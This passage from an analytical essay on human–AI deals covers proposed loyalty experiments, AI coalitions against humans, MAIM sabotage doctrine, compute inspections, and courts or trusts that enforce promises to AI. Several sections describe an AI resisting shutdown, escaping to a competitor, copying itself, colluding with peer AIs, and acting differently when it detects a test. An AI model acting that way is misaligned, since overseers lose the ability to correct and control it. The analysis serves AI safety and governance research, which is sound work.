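| Repeated games | One or several | No | No humans to side with |
| Analysis of the transcripts | One | No | Nothing |

Copies of a model that cooperate on one task want the same result, and one copy's success need not reduce another's. Rival AI systems that united against humans would want different things and have to divide whatever they took, and humans might offer each of them a better deal. A model that is excellent at teamwork could still accept that deal, and one that is bad at teamwork could refuse it if it cared about other AI systems for their own sake.

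An experiment could distinguish these cases by measuring the smallest reward for which an AI would side with humans. Suppose that two agents work for a human operator, and one proposes breaking the operator's rules for a prize of 100 points. The plan succeeds half the time. The second agent can join the plan or report it for a reward, which the researchers vary.

The plan is worth 50 points to the second agent if both agents would receive the full 100, and 25 if they have to split the prize. An agent that cares only about its own points should therefore report the plan for any reward above that value. If it requires at least 40 points to report when the prize is split, the extra 15 are what it will give up for its partner.

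The researchers would then replace the partner with a copy of the second agent, a model from another developer, or a human colleague who proposes the same plan. The table shows how many extra points the second agent would demand under each of four explanations, assuming that any loyalty is worth 15 points.

| Explanation | Copy as partner | Another developer's model | Human colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
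| It cooperates only for its own gain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It is loyal to any colleague | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| It is loyal to its copies | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| It is loyal to AI systems in general | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Only the last row describes rival developers' systems uniting against humans. The case in the third row would be dangerous if one developer's copies were strong enough to act alone, but humans could still look for allies among other systems. The replication with human employees points towards the second row, although it gave the models no reward and no prize to divide.

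Researchers have already built parts of this experiment. The follow-up by Potter and colleagues includes peers from other model families, and a forced choice in which saving the peer harms a human partner whom the model trusts. The missing parts are a prize that the AI systems must divide and a reward for siding with the human. A further version could let the first AI keep the whole prize after the plan succeeded. If the second AI thought there was an even chance of this, joining the plan would be worth only 12.5 points to it, and the smallest reward it would accept for siding with the human would show how far it trusted the first.

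The experiment would need many more trials than the replication used. Researchers would need about 390 trials with each of two partners to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between them, when the true rates are near 50%. They would also need a reward that the model pursues. Points may have little effect on its choices, whereas the agents in July made extensive efforts to pass their tests.

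A harder problem is that a model may detect that it is in an experiment. A misaligned model seeking human trust could report its partner for a small reward in the laboratory but demand far more when the stakes were real. Researchers could partly check for this by hiding the choice inside ordinary work, where the model has less reason to suspect a test, and comparing the reward it demands there with the one it demands in the laboratory.

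## Rival developers, governments and independent bodies as third parties

An AI willing to side with humans may still have to choose between groups of them. Developers compete for customers and governments compete for power, and some may offer an AI better terms than others. As third parties, these rivals could help the humans who made a deal with an AI if the AI broke it, or make those humans keep their own promises.

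### Humanity as a coalition

Salib and Goldstein expect almost everyone, including the police and the government, to side with a company whose AI resists shutdown. Police officers and judges need no special agreement to help the company, because protecting its property is already part of their jobs.

Such broad support also gives the AI a reason to plan a larger attack. If it killed one chief executive to avoid being switched off, many other people would retaliate. An AI that decides to resist therefore has to disable everyone it expects to intervene, which could mean all of humanity. Salib and Goldstein note that the company bears little of this risk. It gains when an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 80% replaces one whose goals overlap by 40%, while people who had no say in the decision share the danger of retaliation. The company may therefore be too quick to provoke an AI, much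 as Austria-Hungary took a greater risk once it had Germany's support.

The coalition can also split. Salib and Goldstein mention that an AI might try to move itself to its owner's competitor in return for some resources or a little freedom. Suppose the competitor would gain 30 from using the AI safely, but there is a 10% chance that the AI escapes the competitor's control and does 1,000 of damage worldwide, 100 of it to the competitor. The competitor accepts because the offer is worth 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 100 = 17 to it, but the deal is worth 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −73 to everyone together.

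Governments could deter the competitor with a fine, which would have to exceed 34 if they would discover the deal half the time. But the AI can choose whom to approach, and it needs only one competitor to accept. If five competitors would each independently refuse with probability 0.8, the chance that at least one accepts is about 67%. Some might also be in countries that would welcome the AI instead of fining the company that took it in. Leading developers are only weeks or months apart, so a government that feared falling behind could find such an offer hard to refuse.

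Humans could split into opposing sides even if every AI did what its developers wanted. Salib and Goldstein point out that if two hostile groups each aligned an AI with their own narrow interests, the two AIs would also be in conflict. An aligned AI may therefore be an ally to only some humans.

### Threatening to disable a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using rivalry between states as a restraint. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

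Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state that alone controlled superintelligence might develop weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrents. It could promise to use the technology peacefully, but its rivals would have no way of holding it to that promise. This commitment problem gives them a reason to act early.

The most likely route to such a lead, in their view, is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. Other states could interrupt it, because advanced AI needs data centres that are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most developers have weak security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, describes a ladder of possible responses, with cyberattacks and tampering with models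 on the lower rungs and the destruction of data centres or chip factories at the top. States might never have to use these measures, because the threat alone could lead them to restrain their own developers.

Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, whereas MAIM would stop a project before it was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to halt Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that a saboteur therefore doesn't need to be identifiable. A developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it would never find out who did it.

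The proposal concerns rivalry between states, but it could also protect humans from an AI. Human oversight would be weakest during a recursion, so Hendrycks and Khoja think even a state's allies would have reason to fear a loss of control. A foreign government that disabled the project to protect itself, as other balancing states do, would also prevent the power shift that makes deals with AI so hard to keep.

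### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Several critics doubt that a state would give up a project because others might destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, who argue that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged.

To illustrate the objection, suppose a state gets 100 if its project succeeds and 50 if it stops. If sabotage only ends the project, the state still gets 50, so it has nothing to lose by continuing, however likely sabotage is. If it would also lose 10 that it had already invested, it should stop only if rivals are at least 83% likely to succeed. If the attack would leave it with nothing, a 50% chance is enough. A harsher response deters better, but it is also closer to an act of war.

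Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a state determined to continue, because it would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow its research. Rivals could also respond in stages, and a state that ignored every warning would make its intentions clear. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to delay a project, but a weaker defence of it as a deterrent, because rivals would have to keep attacking successfully.

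States would also have to know when to attack. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal assumes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has started a recursion. Spies would detect a real one 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there was none. After an alarm, the chance that the recursion is real is only about 30%, so most attacks would hit a project that had not started one. Inspections that cut the false alarm rate to 1% would raise that chance to 81%.

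Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but they blame the race to build superintelligence rather than MAIM, because states would spy on each other and fear the worst even without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to make states more willing to accept inspections, since a state that allowed them would be less likely to be attacked by mistake. This could happen, but the most dangerous period would come first, while states were already threatening each other and had not yet agreed to inspections.

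The time rivals would have to respond is just as uncertain. David Abecassis, another critic, suggests that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, which would be too fast for them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say months to years, and that states could set an earlier limit if a recursion gave too little warning. They don't think the limit has to be exact, since the United States has never said precisely which cyberattack on its infrastructure would lead to a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out.

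Better security for AI projects could make rivals' threats to sabotage them more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, rivals could stop them only with missiles. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, stability likewise depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's work. But developers also need strong security to keep criminals from stealing a model and to keep the model from copying itself elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja ask states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, but following this advice might make it easier for an AI to escape.

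### Whether states have reason to attack

The case for MAIM assumes that falling behind in AI would threaten a state's survival. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers by experts who disagree about this. One of them is Fearon, whose work on the causes of war underlies the bargaining model. He argues that even a state with far better AI could not safely invade a nuclear power.

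Fearon gives several reasons. A state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. It can choose its missiles' routes at random, so that no intelligence can predict them, and add decoys. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city. An attacker would also have to get a huge operation right the first time, with no realistic way to test it. If Fearon is right, a state that falls behind can still protect its most important interests and has much less reason to start a war.

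Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a state that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail might still attack. He describes three ways to prevent such an attack: making it unlikely to succeed, threatening to punish it, and making waiting more attractive by offering the other side something, such as shared technology. Punishment works badly against secret sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Mueller also suggests that China might prefer to let American companies take the lead and then copy them, which would give it little reason to disable their work.

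Fearon's argument is less reassuring about an AI that acts on its own, a danger he says he has no considered view on. Nuclear weapons deter a state because it has cities to lose, and an AI may have none. If governments accepted his argument, they might stop fearing and watching each other's AI projects. No foreign state would then be ready to interrupt a project that was getting out of control.

### How sabotage would affect a deal with an AI

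One government's promise to let an AI keep running does not bind other governments. They might even see the deal as evidence that the AI has become dangerous. This makes it harder for any single government to offer security to an AI.

In the earlier example where system B trusted humans at 0.8, humans had to promise it 17% of the pot. If foreign states had a 5% chance each year of destroying the computers running B, B would have about a 60% chance of surviving for ten years to collect its share. Humans would then have to promise it 29%. They could avoid part of this increase by storing copies of B in several countries, but that would also make B harder to disable if it broke the deal.

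The threat also gives an AI and its host government a common enemy. An AI that feared foreign sabotage would want to help its host protect the data centres. The host would then have more reason to rely on the AI, so the people best placed to switch it off would also be the ones who needed it most.

Sabotage also helps only if rivals can find the AI. It would do little against a system that had already copied itself to computers elsewhere, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that AI systems can reach machines their developer did not mean them to use.

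### Rules that outsiders can enforce

Miles Brundage, whose paper appears in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes between striking a rival that seems to be pulling ahead and enforcing a known standard. A state that fears a strike may not know how to prevent it. If states first agreed on safety and security standards, a developer would know what it had to do, and bystanders could judge whether a threat was justified.

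Brundage thinks inspectors could check compliance by accounting for computing power. A chip can do only a limited number of calculations each second. If inspectors know how many advanced chips a country has and what most of them have been doing, they can work out the most that the rest could have done. Brundage calls the computing power they can't account for "dark compute".

For example, suppose a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 95% of them. If training a dangerous system would take 100,000 chips three months, the missing 50,000 would take six months. Inspections every three months would then have a good chance of finding the training before it was finished. If developers found a way to train the same system with fewer calculations, the missing chips could finish sooner, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the amount of dark compute they accepted.

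Brundage proposes penalties that increase with the seriousness of the breach. Governments could refuse to sell a violator new chips, remotely switch off the ones it has, or impose tariffs and financial sanctions. In extreme cases, a coalition could threaten military action. Countries that complied could get early access to the benefits of AI. The penalties could deter a company from taking in a competitor's misaligned AI, because the company would risk losing the chips it needed to run that AI.

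In another paper in the collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more doubtful about broad treaties. Civilian and military AI look much the same from outside, so an inspector would need to see a state's commercial and military secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that a smaller "cartel" of leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognisable, for instance by giving them special hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep their access to markets. But identifying military systems doesn't show whether civilian ones are misaligned, and leading companies could use a cartel to keep out competitors.

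Voluntary cooperation can still give other humans more warning. A company might let outside evaluators watch its training runs, and two governments might agree to tell each other about accidents. Neither arrangement is binding unless a law, contract or treaty penalizes leaving it. Without a penalty, a company could send the evaluators away just when they had found something serious, though its competitors and its government would at least notice.

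### Who could hold humans to their promises

An AI considering a deal with humans needs to know what would happen if the humans broke it. A guarantor must be strong enough and willing to punish a breach, and the AI must be able to confirm that the guarantor is real. The table compares four possible guarantors of a developer's promise.

| Guarantor | Who would punish the developer | What the AI could check | Whom the guarantor might favour |
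|---|---|---|---|
| A court | A judge, by awarding damages | Rulings in earlier cases | Humans, who write the laws |
| A foundation paid in advance | Its trustees, by suing | Its accounts and earlier payments | Whoever appoints the trustees |
| Public opinion | Customers, employees and journalists | Whether the developer kept earlier promises | Humans |
| A competing developer | The competitor, by taking the AI in | Very little before it left | Itself |

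In every case, the AI would probably get its information through channels that its developer controls. The developer could therefore invent a court ruling or a set of accounts, just as it could invent an offer. A lawyer who could speak to the AI in private might help, but only if the AI could tell that the lawyer was genuine. Private meetings could also be dangerous. Salib and Goldstein oppose a general right to privacy for AI systems, because a system could use it to hide new capabilities.

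### Courts

Under present law, courts would not help an AI. It cannot make an enforceable contract, so anyone who trades with it can refuse to pay, and its owner can take whatever it earns. Salib and Goldstein say that individual judges are unlikely to ignore written law to protect an AI, even if they think doing so would be wise. Legislatures would have to change the law first.

Salib and Goldstein use a simple sale to show how a court could make trade possible. Without a court, the sale is a small prisoner's dilemma because cheating brings 5 instead of 3, so neither side risks trading. If a court can order the cheat to pay, cheating leaves both sides with 2 after legal costs, which is worse than keeping the bargain. To enforce a contract against a human, the court only has to be able to take money from the human, so it doesn't have to be stronger than the AI.

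In Salib and Goldstein's model, a successful one-sided attack brings 5,000, so it takes 1,667 exchanges worth 3 each to bring more. They ignore discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. They say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed.

This is true only if the discounting is light. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking is better. If the value of an exchange falls by 5% a year, the two sides need at least 86 exchanges a year for peace to be worth more than 5,000. An economy with billions of contracts would easily reach that number. But the example shows that fair courts can't keep the peace by themselves if humans have little to sell that the AI wants.

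It is also doubtful that human courts would stay fair. A future government could leave an AI's contracts in place but tax away everything it earned. Salib and Goldstein reply that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who cannot vote, and that few governments tax either group so heavily that its rights become worthless. A government that did so would lose the benefits of trade with them. However, foreign companies and immigrants often have a home government that can complain or retaliate, while an AI would have no such protector unless humans created one.

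A society can have much to gain from respecting a group's property and still contain an institution that gains from seizing it. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Inquisition in Portugal, which pursued merchants of Jewish descent, partly because many were rich, and took everything they owned. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones because they could not recover a loan from someone in prison. Portugal became poorer, but the king and nobility could do little to stop it.

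### Foundations and public promises

A foundation could avoid some of these problems because it can already legally own property and go to court. If a developer failed to pay the foundation that Redwood Research proposes, the foundation could sue without any change in the legal status of AI.

Paying in advance also reduces how much the AI has to trust the developer. Suppose a developer promises an AI 10 for its help, and the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer will pay. The promise is worth 5 to the AI. If the developer instead puts 8 into a foundation at the start and promises the other 2 later, and the AI is 90% sure that the trustees will honor the agreement, the offer is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 8.2. The developer would then need the trustees' help to cheat the AI of most of its payment.

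Someone would also have to watch the trustees, because they might decide that the money would do more good elsewhere, and the AI could not take them to court itself. Every American state allows trusts for the care of pets, and in most states a court can appoint someone to enforce them. A trust for an AI could also name an enforcer, perhaps from an organisation unconnected to the developer. But the enforcer would still be human, and a government that thought the AI dangerous could freeze the money.

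Developers can also make promises that rely on their reputation. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a commitment to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

Nobody has an obvious right to sue Anthropic if it breaks its commitment to keep its models' weights, so any penalty would come from customers, employees and the press. That may be enough, because storing a model's weights costs a large company very little. A promise to give an AI a tenth of the company's profits would be much more tempting to break, and the same penalty might not deter the company. The commitment on weights also gives no protection if Anthropic fails or another company buys it and closes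 it down.

A retired model cannot check whether its weights still exist. But a later model might learn that the company had kept its word to earlier ones, which would make the company's other promises somewhat more believable. Preserving weights could also make shutdown less threatening to an AI that mainly wanted to survive, since someone could run it again. It offers much less to an AI that wants to change the world, because the AI can't act while its weights are in storage.

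### Competitors as a check on developers

The possibility that an AI will leave for a competitor could also make its developer's promises more credible. A developer that would gain 12 by breaking a promise, but lose 20 if the AI left, should keep its word when the AI has at least a 60% chance of getting away.

Relying on an AI's ability to escape to a competitor would be a dangerous way to keep a developer honest. Developers protect their models to keep the chance of escape close to zero, and a model that could escape to an honest competitor could also escape to a criminal. The competitor would want the AI's work and might treat the AI no better than the first developer did. It would also be the AI's ally rather than a guarantor of the deal.

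A competitor could expose a rival developer's broken promises, which would be safer than taking in the AI. It would have a good reason to investigate, because it would gain customers if people thought its rival was dishonest. For the same reason it might exaggerate, so an independent body would have to check its claims.

### Binding an AI that has grown stronger

Courts might also restrain an AI while it is still fairly weak. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI with property has something to lose, so judges could fine it or bar it from certain kinds of business. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems from buying weapons or political influence, or from improving themselves without human oversight, and would require them to report how they use computing power.

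In their view, a fine should depend on how much a violation helps an AI become ungovernable, even if the violation has not yet harmed anyone. Suppose an AI secretly expands its computing power and raises its chance of a successful takeover by two percentage points. If a takeover is worth 5,000 to it and peace 3,000, the violation is worth 0.02 × (5,000 − 3,000) = 40. If regulators detect one violation in four, the fine must exceed 40 ÷ 0.25 = 160 to deter it.

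The AI must also own enough property within a court's reach to cover the fine. As it grows stronger, it may be able to hide its property, resist the people sent to collect the fine or threaten the court. Humans rely on courts for many other purposes, so they would find it hard to destroy them without damaging their own society. An AI that could manage without human society would not have that reason to leave the courts intact.

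In the two-round example, a guarantor that could bind only humans would leave them worse off, because stopping them from attacking would reduce what they could expect from 1.28 to at most 1.16. The AI would agree to give humans an extra 0.12 in round two in return for this protection, but by then no court could enforce that promise.

Courts and foundations are therefore better suited to deals in which the AI does its part first. An AI might reveal a security flaw or show how it had deceived its developer, and a foundation would pay it later. Only the AI would need a guarantor, because humans would already have what they wanted and could refuse to pay.

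If a deal depends on what an AI does after it becomes strong, outsiders need to act before then. Governments could limit computing power to slow the AI's growth, or invest in defences that kept an attack difficult. In the two-round example, humans do as well from peace as from war if their chance of winning in round two falls only to 0.35, instead of 0.2. War in round two would then be worth 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28 to them, so the AI would have to offer them that much. Humans would not need to rely on the AI's promise, but the limits would have to hold in every country where someone could train a stronger system.
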